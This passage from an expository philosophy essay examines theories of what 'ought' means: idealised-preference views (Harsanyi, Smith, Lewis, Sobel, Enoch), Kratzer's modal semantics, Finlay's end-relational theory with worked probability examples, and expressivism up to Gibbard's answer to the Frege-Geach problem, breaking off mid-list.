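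Smith's own theory makes the strongest claim. Evers's *Subjectivist Theories of Normative Language* describes it as the view that an act is morally desirable if and only if *any* sufficiently informed and fully rational observer would desire that the agent do it. So repaying is morally desirable for Mara only if everyone, including Mara, would want her to repay if they were sufficiently informed and fully rational.

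### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi counted a person's preference as moral, rather than merely personal, if she would have it while believing that she had an equal chance of being each of the people affected, with that person's circumstances and tastes. If she chooses rationally under risk, she picks the option with the highest average score, where the scores measure how strongly each person prefers the outcomes.

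Suppose that Mara's decision might affect her friend and her sister. If she keeps the money, Mara scores 10, her sister 6 and her friend 2. If she repays, Mara scores 7 and the other two 6 each. The averages are

keeping the money: (10 + 6 + 2) ÷ 3 = 6

repaying: (7 + 6 + 6) ÷ 3 ≈ 6.33

so the impartial preference is for repaying, although Mara's personal preference is for keeping the money. Repaying does not win because its scores are more equal. If keeping the money gave Mara 12 instead of 10, its average would be 6.67, and the impartial preference would be for keeping it.

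The calculation assumes that a point for Mara is worth the same as a point for her friend. Nothing in Mara's own choices shows this. Doubling all her scores would describe her preferences equally well, since her ranking of the outcomes and the gambles she would accept among them would stay the same. But the averages would become 9.33 for keeping the money and 8.67 for repaying, which reverses the verdict. Adding five points to both of her scores would not change the verdict, because it would raise both averages equally. So the method needs a common unit for different people's preferences, though not a common zero. Harsanyi thought that people could find this unit by imagining themselves in each other's places. He assumed that human beings are psychologically alike once one allows for differences in taste and upbringing. That is a substantial assumption, and it has to correctly establish how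 much stronger one person's preference is than another's, as well as which is stronger.

Even with a common unit, Mara can ask what this preference has to do with her. She knows she is Mara and has no chance of being her friend instead. Someone who thinks she ought to be impartial will say this knowledge doesn't matter, but the calculation doesn't explain that "ought".

### A pill that makes everyone want to murder

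On an idealised view, murder is wrong because people would oppose it under the right conditions. If a pill made everyone want to murder by confusing them or giving them false beliefs, idealisation would remove its effects and murder would stay wrong. But the pill might instead change people's basic desires and leave their knowledge, imagination and reasoning intact. Informed people would then favour murder, which raises the question of whether murder would become right.

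It is very hard to believe that it would, since the victims would lose as much as ever. The difficulty is called modal because it concerns what would be right in merely possible circumstances. Impartiality doesn't remove the difficulty, because an observer with no stake in the matter could still have whatever basic desires the pill produces. Lewis denies that his theory quite implies that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but admits that it "comes too close for comfort".

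A common reply fixes "right" to the values we actually have. There are two ways to read the claim that an act is right if people would favour it under ideal conditions:

- Unfixed: an act in a possible situation is right if the people *in that situation* would, under ideal conditions, favour it.
- Fixed: an act in a possible situation is right if people *as they actually are* would, under ideal conditions, favour its being done in that situation.

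On the fixed reading, murder would still be wrong if everyone took the pill, because we, who haven't taken it, oppose murder in that situation too. Philosophers call a word rigid if it keeps its actual reference when we use it to describe other possibilities. If English speakers had also called tails "legs", dogs would still have had four legs, though the sentence "Dogs have five legs" would have been true in their language.

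Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a version of this reply in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He argues that spelling out what "should" stands for would take a very long sentence, with questions such as whether everyone survived, how many people are happy and whether they control their own lives. The sentence would also have to specify the arguments that would sway the speaker, so the speaker's present values only approximate what the word stands for. He compares rightness to the remainder when a number is divided by 5. A creature that simply saw remainders, without knowing how its brain worked them out, might mistake them for a basic physical property like electric charge, but it would still be correct that a group of 17 objects has remainder 2.

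Changing the creature's brain would not change the remainder of 17. By the same reasoning, the pill would not change the answer to the question we ask when we ask whether murder is right. People who took it would be answering a different question, even if they used the same word. But this version needs some way to distinguish an argument that persuades a person from a cause that merely alters her, as the pill does, and some things, such as a frightening film about war, might do both.

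The reply gets the right verdict, but it implies that people who had taken the pill could say "Murder is right" and, as they used the word, speak truly. They would not be overlooking anything, and our only ground for preferring our use of "right" to theirs would be that it is ours. Lewis suspected that the reply makes the worry harder to express but does not remove it.

The fixed reading also deals only with what would be right if people *were* to take the pill. Suppose we discovered that somebody had put the pill in the water supply centuries ago, and that actual human beings would favour murder if they were fully informed. On the fixed reading, we would have discovered that murder is right. Most people would sooner conclude that human beings have terrible values. A defender can correctly say that we have excellent evidence against any such discovery, but the critic objects to what would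 follow from it.

### Why should a preference theorist idealise?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things valuable should want to correct the desires first. According to Sobel's account, Enoch compares desires to a watch. It makes sense to check the watch's battery because there is a fact about the time that the watch may get wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no defect. Similarly, if some things were good for Mara independently of her desires, informed desires might be better at detecting them. But a preference theorist denies that there is anything for desires to detect.

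Enoch grants for the sake of argument that idealised views give the right verdicts, but he thinks a good theory needs some other rationale, since many different theories could be made to fit those verdicts. Lewis had appealed to ordinary practice, in which people who are unsure whether something would be good try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that they do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value to find. He concedes that his objection does not apply to a theorist who openly proposes to revise ordinary thinking about value. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, since Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their theories as proposals of this kind.

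Sobel's main reply is that information shows people what they are choosing. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, he says, the taster should have a clean palate and be equally hungry each time, and the order of the flavours should vary. The designers need not know which flavour will win, or think that any flavour is best apart from the taster's liking it. They only want the taster to find out what each flavour is like. Likewise, the woman in Sobel's example wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. If her desire would not survive an accurate picture, then in one sense it was never a desire for *that* marriage. She needs facts about what life with her sweetheart would be like, and a preference theorist can accept that there are such facts. Henry Sidgwick had the same thing in mind when he wrote of "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

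This seems too quick to settle the pineapple case, because someone who has never tasted pineapple lacks a desire for it rather than having a mistaken one. Sobel answers that a good can suit a person who doesn't yet want it, which is why visitors ask local people where to eat and don't find the advice alien. Hubin would say that such visitors already want a good meal and are only learning how to get one. If so, their actual desires are enough, without any appeal to hypothetical ones. Sobel admits that this makes views based on actual desires much more plausible.

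A perfect forecast may also be impossible. Sobel argued in earlier work that nobody could get an accurate impression of all her possible first kisses, because after the first few she would no longer experience them as someone who had never kissed anyone. This is a serious problem for the idea of *full* information, though Sobel still thinks informed desires give the best available account of well-being.

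Sobel's reply works best for corrections that make a desire fit its object. It doesn't explain why Firth's observer should have no personal stake, or why Harsanyi's chooser should have an equal chance of being each person. Mara can have a perfectly accurate picture of both the trip and her friend's disappointment and still care more about the trip, so a theorist who wants impartiality needs a different argument for it. Dale Dorsey has complained that critics and defenders both overlook how much the roles of idealisation can differ. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel's reply.

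### Are "rational" and "ideal" normative terms?

Suppose that what Mara ought to do is what she would want if she were fully rational, and that being fully rational includes wanting what one ought to want. The account then uses "ought" to explain "ought". To avoid this circle, Sobel (2017) distinguishes procedural from substantive idealisation in *How to be a Subjectivist*. A substantive condition would require a person to desire what is worthy of desire. A procedural condition might require her to have coherent desires or an accurate idea of what each option would be like. Procedural conditions do not rule out in advance anything she might end up wanting.

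A procedural condition can favour no particular desire and still be arbitrary. Nobody thinks that Mara ought to do what she would want on a Tuesday while wearing a hat. Sobel says that the procedure should reveal what the person really cares about, but people disagree about which conditions do that. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that requirements such as calm reflection, full information and plenty of time are preferences about preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional rather than calm.

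One could let each person's own standards decide how to idealise her preferences. If these are the standards she actually has, some actual preferences have authority without correction, and Enoch can ask why the others need correcting. If they are the standards she would have after idealisation, one must first say how to idealise those standards.

An idealised view need not be circular. A theorist may choose full information because she thinks it is the best condition, without putting the word "best" into her definition. Similarly, people chose the metre because it was useful, but someone who says that a table is two metres long is not saying anything about usefulness. Brandt's and Lewis's conditions, which concern information and imagination, look descriptive enough to avoid circularity. Harsanyi's look less so, because he excluded preferences based on malice or envy, and it is hard to see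 why he would do that unless he already thought they should not count. Smith accepted that his analysis was not a reduction. It may still be informative to learn how "right" and "rational" are connected, but someone who wants to explain all normative words in terms of preferences needs more than that.

### What if idealised people disagree?

Two people might know everything relevant to Mara's case, reason flawlessly and still disagree, because one cares most about keeping promises and the other about adventure. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this kind of failure to converge a recurring problem for theories that explain value in terms of our responses.

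If being right means that every ideal observer would favour the act, and ideal observers disagree about whether Mara should repay the money, then neither repaying it nor keeping it is right. If they disagreed about everything, nothing would be right. Smith accepts a consequence of this sort because he thinks claims about what is right presuppose that fully rational people would agree. He had already noted in 1989 that someone could accept a theory like his as an account of moral concepts and still think that all moral judgments are false.

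Other theorists let the truth of "ought" claims vary from person to person. Williams allowed that people can have different reasons even after sound deliberation, and on Lewis's theory "we" may have to mean only the speaker and people with similar dispositions. This keeps many of these claims from being false. But a view that makes Mara's own idealised preferences decisive implies that she ought to keep the money if she would still want to after the best deliberation possible for her.

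Smith thought there was some reason to expect agreement, because moral argument has often produced it and because rational people try to make their desires more coherent. Evers thinks Smith fails to show that agreement is inevitable, which his view requires. Sobel doubts it too. He finds immorality "mean and selfish" but not necessarily incoherent, and he would be surprised if every immoral person were making some non-moral mistake. A selfish person with perfectly consistent desires does seem possible. Past success in moral argument is weak evidence about what such a person would come to want, because the people who persuaded each other mostly had a good deal in common to begin with. Sobel accepts that people's attitudes are not a plausible basis for morality and defends his view only for well-being and reasons for action.

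Even if all fully rational people would agree, "ought" might not reduce to preferences. There would be one correct answer about what Mara ought to do, whatever she or anyone else actually wanted, and Evers classes Smith's theory as objectivist for roughly this reason. Smith could still say that the answer is correct because rational people would share a desire, though his opponents would say that rational people would share that desire because they would all see the correct answer.

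## The view that "ought" says what an end calls for

People use "ought" for more than telling each other what to do. "The train ought to be here by now" is about what is likely. "To catch the train, you ought to take a taxi" is about the means to an end. "Catholics ought not to eat meat on Fridays" is about a rule, and "Mara ought to repay" is usually about morality. Desire-based and idealised views suit some of these remarks, but not the first, since nobody's desires make it likely that the train is here. Either "ought" has several unrelated meanings, as "bank" does, or it has one meaning that fits all these uses.

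The comparison with "bank" is not very plausible, because related words such as "must" and "may" vary in the same way. Kratzer's *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* (1977) compares "All Maori children must learn the names of their ancestors" with "The ancestors of the Maoris must have arrived from Tahiti". The first is about a duty and the second about what the evidence shows. Evers adds that the same overlap occurs in many languages, which would be a strange coincidence if the meanings were unrelated.

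Some languages do have separate words, however. Broome reports in *A Linguistic Turn in the Philosophy of Normativity?* that the first recorded examples of the predictive "ought" in English date from the late 17th century, whereas the other uses go back to the 11th. He thinks philosophers can safely set the predictive use aside. But a newer use can have the same meaning as an older one, so the dates don't show that the word is ambiguous.

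### A set of possibilities and a ranking

The standard account in linguistics comes mainly from Angelika Kratzer. On this account, a word like "must" or "ought" has a fixed meaning with two gaps, which the context fills. One gap is for a set of relevant possibilities, the "modal base". The other is for something that ranks them, the "ordering source". Zvolenszky (2007), in *The Lost Pillar of Deontic Modality*, gives definitions that come to this:

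- "It must be that p" is true if and only if p is true in *all* the highest-ranked possibilities in the set.
- "It can be that p" is true if and only if p is true in *at least one* of them.

"Ought" works like "must", but is weaker. One of Broome's examples is "You ought to thank the cashier for the receipt she has just given you". The relevant possibilities are those compatible with your circumstances, including that she has just handed you a receipt. They are ranked by the rules of politeness. You thank her in all the highest-ranked possibilities, so the sentence is true.

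The ranking differs in other contexts. For the remark about the train, possibilities rank higher the more likely they are. If someone at a cheese-tasting says "You ought to try this one", the ranking comes from what you like. So ranking by preference is only one of several options. Someone who ranked possibilities by Mara's desires would get something close to the desire-based view of "Mara ought to repay". But someone who thinks morality is independent of all preferences can use the same semantics with a moral ranking. Kratzer's account is compatible with both views, so we can't use it to decide which is right.

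The simplest version of this view gives "ought" and "must" the same meaning, although it makes sense to say "You don't have to, but you ought to". Broome describes a fix in which "must" concerns all the possibilities that rank high enough, and "ought" concerns only the highest-ranked ones. For example, perhaps you must grade every exam and ought to add useful comments as well.

Another of Broome's objections is harder to answer. Suppose you ought to visit your mother-in-law, and you ought not to visit her without telling her you are coming. In all the highest-ranked possibilities you visit and tell her, so the semantics implies that you ought to tell her. Broome thinks this doesn't follow, because you may not be going to visit, even though you still could.

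Finlay (2009), in *What ought probably means, and why you can't detach it*, objects that the standard account explains "ought" by words such as "best" and "duty", which need explaining just as much. He admits that this may be asking too much of linguists. He also thinks the account handles means and ends badly, as in "If Jorja wants to skip school, she ought to feign illness". If we add Jorja's wish to the facts of the situation, the best possibilities may still be ones in which she goes to school. If we add it to the ranking instead, it may be outweighed by other things there, such as the value of education. Yet the sentence seems true however much education matters.

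### From predictions to means

Finlay's end-relational theory drops the ranking and starts from the predictive "ought". He proposes that "It ought to rain tomorrow" is true if and only if rain is more likely than any relevant alternative, given certain background facts. This is a claim about probability, not a forecast, since people can say without contradiction that it ought to have rained today but didn't.

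To get from here to the "ought" of means, Finlay adds an end to the background facts. An end, in his sense, is any possible future outcome, whether or not anyone wants it. "In order that E, A ought to be done" is true if and only if, for every relevant alternative B,

P(A, given E and the background facts) > P(B, given E and the background facts).

On this view, you ought to do A for an end if, given that the end comes about, A is the act most likely to have come before it. "Must" is the limiting case, in which A came first in every possibility where the end comes about. Without the requirement that A come first, the view would imply that you must land hard in order to jump off a roof, since everyone who jumps off a roof lands hard.

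Finlay's definition seems backwards because it uses the probability of the act given the end, whereas we normally choose means by asking how likely the end is given the act. He defines "ought" this way partly to keep the same form as the predictive "ought", and partly to account for "must". If a taxi is the only way for Mara to catch a train, she must take one, even if it gives her only a small chance of catching it. The probability that she took a taxi, given that she caught the train, is 1.

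### Catching a train

Suppose that the end is for Mara to catch a train, and that her chance of catching it is 0.9 by taxi, 0.5 by bus and 0.1 on foot. To work out how likely each option is *given* that she catches it, we also need to know how likely each option was beforehand. By Bayes' theorem,

P(taxi, given success) = P(taxi) × P(success, given taxi) ÷ P(success).

If the three options were equally likely beforehand, the figure for the taxi is (1/3 × 0.9) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. But if Mara hates paying for taxis and usually takes the bus, the prior chances might be 0.1 for the taxi, 0.6 for the bus and 0.3 for walking. The figure for the bus is then (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ 0.42, or about 0.71.

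| Option | Chance of catching the train | Chance of the option given success, equal priors | Chance of the option given success, Mara's habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Bus | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Walking | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The last column gives the right guess about what Mara did. If we know her habits and hear that she caught the train, we should think she probably went by bus. But it would be absurd to tell her that she ought to take the bus *because* she usually does. Without some control over the prior probabilities, Finlay's definition would let even a bad habit determine what someone ought to do.

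Finlay therefore leaves the person's dispositions out of the background facts and treats each option as equally likely to be chosen, an assumption he calls "symmetry of choice". Each option's chance of success is then multiplied by the same number, so the most reliable means is always the most probable one given success. Finlay defends the assumption against the worry that it is just a device for getting the right answer by pointing out that Kratzer also has to ignore what people are disposed to do. The assumption also matches how we reason when we know nothing about someone's habits. If a stranger caught the train, we would say "She probably took a taxi, then".

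Evers (2010), in *The End-Relational Theory of ‘Ought’ and the Weight of Reasons*, shows that equal chances of *choosing* each option are not enough, because some acts are hard to carry out. Suppose taxis are scarce, only one attempt in ten to get one succeeds, and anyone who fails misses the train. With equal chances of trying each option, the bus is again the most probable option given that the person catches the train, at about 0.72, even though a taxi is the most reliable means for anyone who gets one. Finlay responded by making the *performance* of each option equally likely. But then "You ought to win the lottery" seems true relative to the end of becoming rich, only because we pretend that winning is as likely as anything else.

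Evers considers this a minor worry because we could keep the real odds among the background facts and call the lottery sentence false. Counting attempts as the options may be simpler. Trying for a scarce taxi gives Mara only a 0.09 chance of success, so she ought to take the bus, which is sensible advice.

### Ends that nobody mentions

Finlay extends the theory to every normative "ought", including the moral one. When a speaker doesn't mention an end, the context has to supply one. "Mara ought to repay" might mean that, given that her friend's trust in her survives, she is more likely to repay than to do anything else instead. In a moral conversation the end might be general human wellbeing. It should not be "that Mara does what is right" if the aim is to explain normative words in other terms.

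On this view, the meaning of an "ought" sentence doesn't include anyone's preferences. Preferences affect which end the speaker chooses and what the speaker recommends by saying the sentence. *Confusion of Tongues* (Gregory 2015), a review of Finlay's 2014 book of the same name, illustrates this with someone kicking a photocopier. A bystander says, "To make it scan, you have to log in first." Strictly, this means that the machine scans only if the user has logged in, but the bystander is also recommending logging in. Finlay thinks that when a speaker doesn't state the end, listeners naturally assume it is one the speaker wants.

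The hearer's desires matter in a similar way. In "If Jorja intends to skip school, she ought to feign illness", the first clause identifies the end in question and shows why anyone would raise it. Finlay compares it to "If you want biscuits, there are some on the table", since the biscuits are there whether you want them or not. If Jorja does intend to skip school, it seems to follow that she ought to feign illness, which is awkward if she ought to be in class. On Finlay's theory, it follows only that she ought to feign illness *in order to skip school*.

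This makes the theory different from speaker subjectivism, though critics have treated the two as the same. Richard Joyce imagined a judge at the Nuremberg trials who scandalized people by condemning the defendants and repeatedly adding "by our moral standards". Evers (2011) recounts Finlay's reply in *Weight for Stephen Finlay*. Finlay said that the judge, on his theory, would not mention anyone's standards, but would talk about human wellbeing and what the Nazis did to it. The judge speaks because human wellbeing is *his* end, but he does not assert that it is.

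### When the hearer rejects the end

A friend will stop telling Mara to take a taxi if she says she doesn't care about catching the train, but people will keep telling her to repay a loan even if she says she doesn't care about the person who lent her the money. Moral claims still apply when the hearer rejects the end, which seems to show that they aren't about means to an end.

Part of Finlay's reply is that the truth of an end-relational claim never depended on the hearer's desires. Chrisman, in *Confusion of Tongues*, another review of the book, explains that "Max ought to turn himself in" can therefore be true of a Max who wants only to evade arrest. What still needs explaining is why anyone would bother to say it to him. Finlay's answer is that leaving out the end is a way of applying pressure. The speaker talks as if Max already shared the end, when plainly he doesn't, and so demands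 that he share it. A parent does something similar by telling a shouting child "We don't shout in this house". (Finlay explains much moral disagreement along the same lines, as a clash of preferences rather than beliefs.)

This explains well why people go on saying such things. But Max can agree that turning himself in is what the end calls for, and that the speaker demands it, and still ask why he should care. Someone who thinks that moral claims have authority over Max will feel that Finlay has explained why they sound authoritative but not the authority itself. Finlay denies that there is anything more to explain.

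The theory is less convincing about actions that ought to be done for their own sake. Finlay takes "for its own sake" literally, so "Max ought to live morally" can mean that, given that Max lives morally, he most probably lives morally. That is trivially true, and Finlay thinks people say it only to exert pressure. Chrisman objects that "Max ought to count blades of grass for its own sake" would be just as true. He suggests that Finlay might say we reject the grass claim because we don't share the preference behind it, not because it is false. That would explain our reaction, but most people think the claim is false.

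Gregory's broader worry is that pressure on a listener explains talk better than it explains thought. If Mara thinks hard and changes her mind about how she ought to live, we expect her to behave differently, even though she has said nothing to anyone. Finlay answers that thought has counterparts to these features of conversation, since people can think sarcastically. But Mara's private change of mind doesn't look much like a rhetorical device.

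### Weighing reasons from different ends

It seems that Mara ought to repay if and only if she has more reason to repay than not to. Evers argues that Finlay can't explain this. For Finlay, a reason helps to explain why an act is conducive to an end, so it would be natural to weigh reasons by how probable the act makes the end. This works well when there is only one end. Mara has most reason to take the taxi, and she ought to take it.

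When two reasons serve different ends, we can't compare their weight by probability alone. Suppose that repaying gives a 0.7 chance of keeping the friend's trust, and that keeping the money gives a 0.9 chance of a pleasant weekend. The second probability is higher, but the reason to repay may still be weightier because the trust matters more. We also can't always compare the two reasons by how much they contribute to some further end. Evers doubts that there always is one, for instance when morality conflicts with self-interest.

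Finlay suggested to him that weight might also depend on how much someone cares about the end. If Mara's concern for the trust is 10 and her concern for the weekend is 3, repaying scores 7 and keeping the money 2.7, so the balance of reasons favours repaying. But on Finlay's theory, Mara still ought to keep the money *in order to have a pleasant weekend*. So an "ought" claim can be true even when the balance of reasons is against the act.

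One could restore the connection by making "ought" relative to the end of getting the highest score. Evers objects that if only one act gets the highest score, then Mara not only ought to do it but must, so the difference between the two words disappears. Evers also objects that, since the scores represent preferences, "ought" claims would then be partly about preferences, and Finlay could no longer use his reply to Joyce.

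Evers concludes that Finlay should deny that the one claim logically implies the other. Speakers ordinarily say that someone ought to do something only when they prefer it to the alternatives, so listeners can infer how the speaker weighs the reasons. He finds this acceptable, but it is a real concession, because if Mara cares about different things from the speaker, she learns nothing about how the reasons weigh for her.

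### Several ends at once

People often say what they ought to do after considering several things they want. Finlay's example is Letty, who wants to live near her family, in affordable housing and in a mild climate. Every place she could move to offers only two of these, so no option is a means to having all three. Finlay proposes that her "ought" is relative to whichever achievable combination she most prefers. Her preference determines the end, but again it is not part of what she says.

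Evers has a counterexample. Someone wants both a job and an affordable flat. Option A gives a 0.7 chance of the job and 0.3 of the flat, and option B gives 0.5 of each. If the two are independent, the chances of getting both are

A: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

B: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

so relative to the combined end this person ought to choose B. But someone who cares much more about the job may reasonably prefer A, and conclude "I ought to choose A". If the job is worth 10 and the flat 5, and the values simply add up, A scores 8.5 and B scores 7.5.

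Finlay could say the end here is to maximise the score, but that puts preferences into the meaning of the sentence. Or he could say the end is to have a 0.7 chance of a job and a 0.3 chance of a flat. Evers admits that this looks contrived and that he doesn't know how to answer the complaint. This seems the most serious difficulty for keeping preferences out of what "ought" means, because such choices are ordinary.

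Broome thinks that claims about what you ought to do relative to particular ends leave out a further "ought". In his cheese-tasting example, you know that you would love the cheese and that it may be bad for you. You ought to try it as far as pleasure goes, and ought not to as far as health goes, but you can still ask whether you ought to try it given both facts. According to Broome, this last "ought" is the one it is rational to act on and the one philosophers mainly care about. He allows that it might fit Kratzer's semantics, if there is a final ranking that takes everything into account.

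Finlay denies that any "ought" is independent of all ends. Someone torn between two ends can usually consult a third, such as having the fewest regrets. But suppose King Cepheus has only two ends, saving his kingdom and saving his daughter, and he can't do both. Finlay accepts that Cepheus can decide what to do, but that there is no further question about what he *ought* to do. Most people would think Cepheus could ask that question and worry about getting the answer wrong.

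## The view that "ought" expresses a preference rather than reporting one

Allan Gibbard, a leading expressivist, holds that King Cepheus's question about what he ought to do is the same as the question of what to do. If Cepheus concludes that he ought to save the kingdom, he has formed a plan, not a belief about ends or probabilities, and he expresses that plan when he says "I ought to save the kingdom". Expressivists think people also express attitudes when they make other normative claims, such as "Mara ought to repay".

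### From feelings to preferences

Expressivists have disagreed about which attitude people voice. A. J. Ayer, writing in the 1930s, thought it was a feeling. As a logical positivist, he believed that a sentence states something only if it is true or false by definition or if observation could in principle test it. He thought "Lying is wrong" meets neither condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* explains that, on his account, the sentence amounts to "Lying!!", where the exclamation marks show a special kind of moral disapproval.

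C. L. Stevenson began from how people use ethical words, which seemed to him to be more for influencing each other than for passing on information. He thought that these words have "emotive meaning", a tendency, acquired over a history of use, to produce feelings in hearers and to result from feelings in speakers. He rejected the view that moral claims report attitudes, partly because people could then settle moral questions by introspection or a popular vote, depending on whose attitudes counted. (He also thought that people can disagree in attitude without disagreeing about any facts.)

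R. M. Hare compared moral claims to commands. On his view, someone who says "Mara ought to repay" is telling Mara to repay and telling everyone in a relevantly similar situation, including themselves, to do the same. This explains why a person who condemns one lie and not another must be able to point to some further difference between the two. Otherwise the person is inconsistent, like an officer who gives a general order and then objects when somebody follows it.

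Simon Blackburn added attitudes towards other attitudes to explain complicated moral sentences. Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) appealed to the acceptance of norms, which are rules that forbid, permit or require acts. Roughly, to call an act irrational is to express acceptance of norms that forbid it, and to call it wrong is to say that it would be rational for the agent to feel guilty and for others to feel resentment. In 2003 Gibbard replaced norms with plans. People can plan for situations they will never be in, so someone who says that Mara ought to repay may be expressing a plan to repay if ever in exactly Mara's position. Some critics doubt that people form such plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on non-cognitivism, Ayars suggests that the speaker instead decides, on Mara's behalf, that she is to repay.

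James Dreier proposed that the attitude is a preference, and Silk, in *Hybrid Theories*, describes how he has developed that proposal. These philosophers explain the *judgment* that Mara ought to repay as an attitude, which they hope to describe without normative words, and they see no need to add a normative property. None of them claims that what she ought to do is the same as what anybody prefers.

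### The argument from motivation

Suppose a man sees Timmy drowning and says "I must help Timmy". If he has no intention of helping, it seems that he didn't mean what he said. But if he says only that Timmy will drown unless he helps, he can mean it without intending to help. Silk remarks that such a person may be a monster but needn't be inconsistent. The difference is easy to explain if "I must help" expresses a plan or a preference.

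Many non-cognitivists have turned this observation into an argument:

1. Necessarily, anyone who judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
2. Beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a separate desire.
3. So if the judgment were only a belief, someone could make it without having the desire, and would then have no motivation.
4. By the first premise, this is impossible. The judgment must therefore be a desire-like attitude, or at least include one.

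Michael Smith's theory of fully rational desire also starts from these premises, but he tried to keep the claim that moral judgments are beliefs, which expressivists give up.

The usual objection is that amoralists, people who make moral judgments and don't care about them, seem possible. Mara might say "I know I ought to repay, but that doesn't matter to me at all", and mean it. Hare thought that such a person uses "ought" in inverted commas, to say that repaying is what other people call right. Some amoralists may do this, but one who has thought about a moral question and concluded that everyone else is wrong can't be reporting what other people call right.

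An expressivist might instead compare moral claims to apologies. Someone who says "I'm sorry" without feeling sorry has still apologised, because the words express regret by convention. This helps explain how Mara can say that she ought to repay without having the attitude her words express, but she could also think it without saying anything. We wouldn't say that someone who feels no regret *is* sorry, so the comparison doesn't show how Mara can make the judgment without the attitude.

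It may be better to weaken the first premise. Hare imagined missionaries translating the moral words of a community of cannibals. He thought they should choose a translation mainly by whether people there generally use the word to guide their choices. This suggests that moral judgments *normally* motivate people in a society, which allows for some amoralists. But if one person can make the judgment without any motivation, the argument no longer shows that the judgment is an attitude. Smith's weaker premise, that moral judgments motivate rational people, doesn't help expressivists either. If the judgment consists in an attitude, irrational people who make it should have the attitude too.

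*Expressivism and Moore's Paradox* tests whether moral claims express attitudes by comparing them with ordinary assertions. "It's raining, but I don't believe it is" sounds absurd because people express a belief when they assert something. If "Lying is wrong" expressed disapproval in the same way, "Lying is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" should sound just as absurd. It sounds odd, but we would understand an amoralist who said it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many remarks of this kind don't seem incoherent.

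Even the strong first premise would not rule out speaker subjectivism. If "I ought to repay" reports one of the speaker's attitudes, and people are nearly always right about their own attitudes, then those who sincerely say it will nearly always have some motivation. So the argument supports connecting moral judgments with attitudes, but it is not a strong reason to think that the judgments express attitudes rather than report them.

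### Lying and getting your little brother to lie

The best-known objection to expressivism comes from Peter Geach, and John Searle arrived at a version of it independently. Consider this argument:

Lying is wrong.

If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

Geach's 1965 example was about tormenting the cat rather than lying. The argument is clearly valid. Ayer could say that someone who asserts the first premise expresses disapproval of lying. But a person who sees nothing wrong with lying can still accept the conditional, so the words "lying is wrong" can't express disapproval there. If they have a different meaning in the conditional, the argument equivocates, as this one does: "My money is in a bank, and banks are beside rivers, so my money is beside a river."

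Hare responded to the embedding problem by pointing out that a word can keep the same meaning in sentences that do different things. "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" are true in different circumstances, but "green" means the same in both. An expressivist can likewise say that the attitude a complex sentence expresses depends, in some regular way, on the attitudes its parts would express on their own. But it is difficult to say what the complex attitudes are and to show why it is inconsistent to accept the premises of a valid argument and reject its conclusion.

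Blackburn suggested in 1984 that the conditional expresses approval of a pattern of attitudes in which disapproval of getting your brother to lie follows disapproval of lying. A person who disapproves of lying and approves of this pattern, but doesn't mind getting her brother to lie, has what Blackburn called a "fractured sensibility". Critics agree that something is wrong with her, but deny that it is a logical inconsistency. She lacks a combination of attitudes that she approves of, much as someone may approve of patience but be impatient.

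### Gibbard's grid

Gibbard's solution uses possible worlds, as Kratzer's account of "ought" does, but pairs each world with a set of norms. Someone with a complete opinion would have settled both how things are and what to forbid, permit and require. Anyone whose opinion is less complete rules out some of these pairs and leaves others open.

We can apply this to Geach's argument using just two worlds and two sets of norms. In one world, getting a child to lie harms the child, and in the other it doesn't. The strict norms forbid only lying and harming children, and the lax norms forbid nothing. For simplicity, an act counts as wrong in a pair of a world and a set of norms if those norms forbid it, given the facts in that world. A cross marks a pair that a premise rules out, with the premise in brackets.

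| | Strict norms | Lax norms |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a child to lie harms the child | remains | ✗ ("Lying is wrong") |
| Getting a child to lie is harmless | ✗ (the conditional) | ✗ ("Lying is wrong") |

"Lying is wrong" rules out both pairs with the lax norms, whatever the facts are. The conditional rules out the pair in which lying is wrong but getting your brother to lie is not. In the remaining pair, getting your brother to lie is wrong. If someone accepts both premises and denies the conclusion, no pair is left, so she could not make up her mind about everything without abandoning one of these judgments.

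The grid also shows why people who don't disapprove of lying can accept the conditional, which on its own leaves both lax pairs open. Because each pair combines facts with norms, Gibbard can also handle sentences that mix the two, such as "Either Pat is in town or Alex may skateboard", from Starr's chapter in Charlow and Chrisman's *Deontic Modality*. This sentence rules out every pair in which Pat is away and the norms forbid Alex to skateboard. Starr shows that it is a problem for theories that keep facts and preferences in two separate lists. The sentence is compatible with Pat being in town or away, and with preferring that Alex skateboards or that he doesn't, so it deletes nothing from either list, and these theories absurdly imply that it conveys nothing.

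Cian Dorr has a different worry about mixed sentences. Suppose someone believes George will do whatever is wrong. She comes to think that hitting Sam is wrong, and infers that George will hit Sam. The inference is valid on Gibbard's account. But if expressivism is correct, only her attitude to hitting Sam has changed. She has reached a new belief about George without learning anything about him, which looks like wishful thinking. Some philosophers reply that a solution to the embedding problem would be enough to make her reasoning reasonable. Mark van Roojen disagrees, because logic shows only that she can't consistently keep all her present judgments and reject the conclusion. People normally need evidence to decide which to give up, so expressivists must also explain how evidence can bear on attitudes.

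### Three places for "not"

The grid lets Gibbard say which judgments are inconsistent. Whether he can explain *why* they are is less clear, and the difficulty already arises with the word "not". Nicholas Unwin noticed that there are three places to put it in "Jon thinks that murder is wrong":

- Jon does *not* think that murder is wrong. Perhaps he has never considered it.
- Jon thinks that murder is *not* wrong. He has considered it and thinks that murder is permissible.
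- Jon thinks that *not* murdering is wrong. He thinks that people are obliged to murder.

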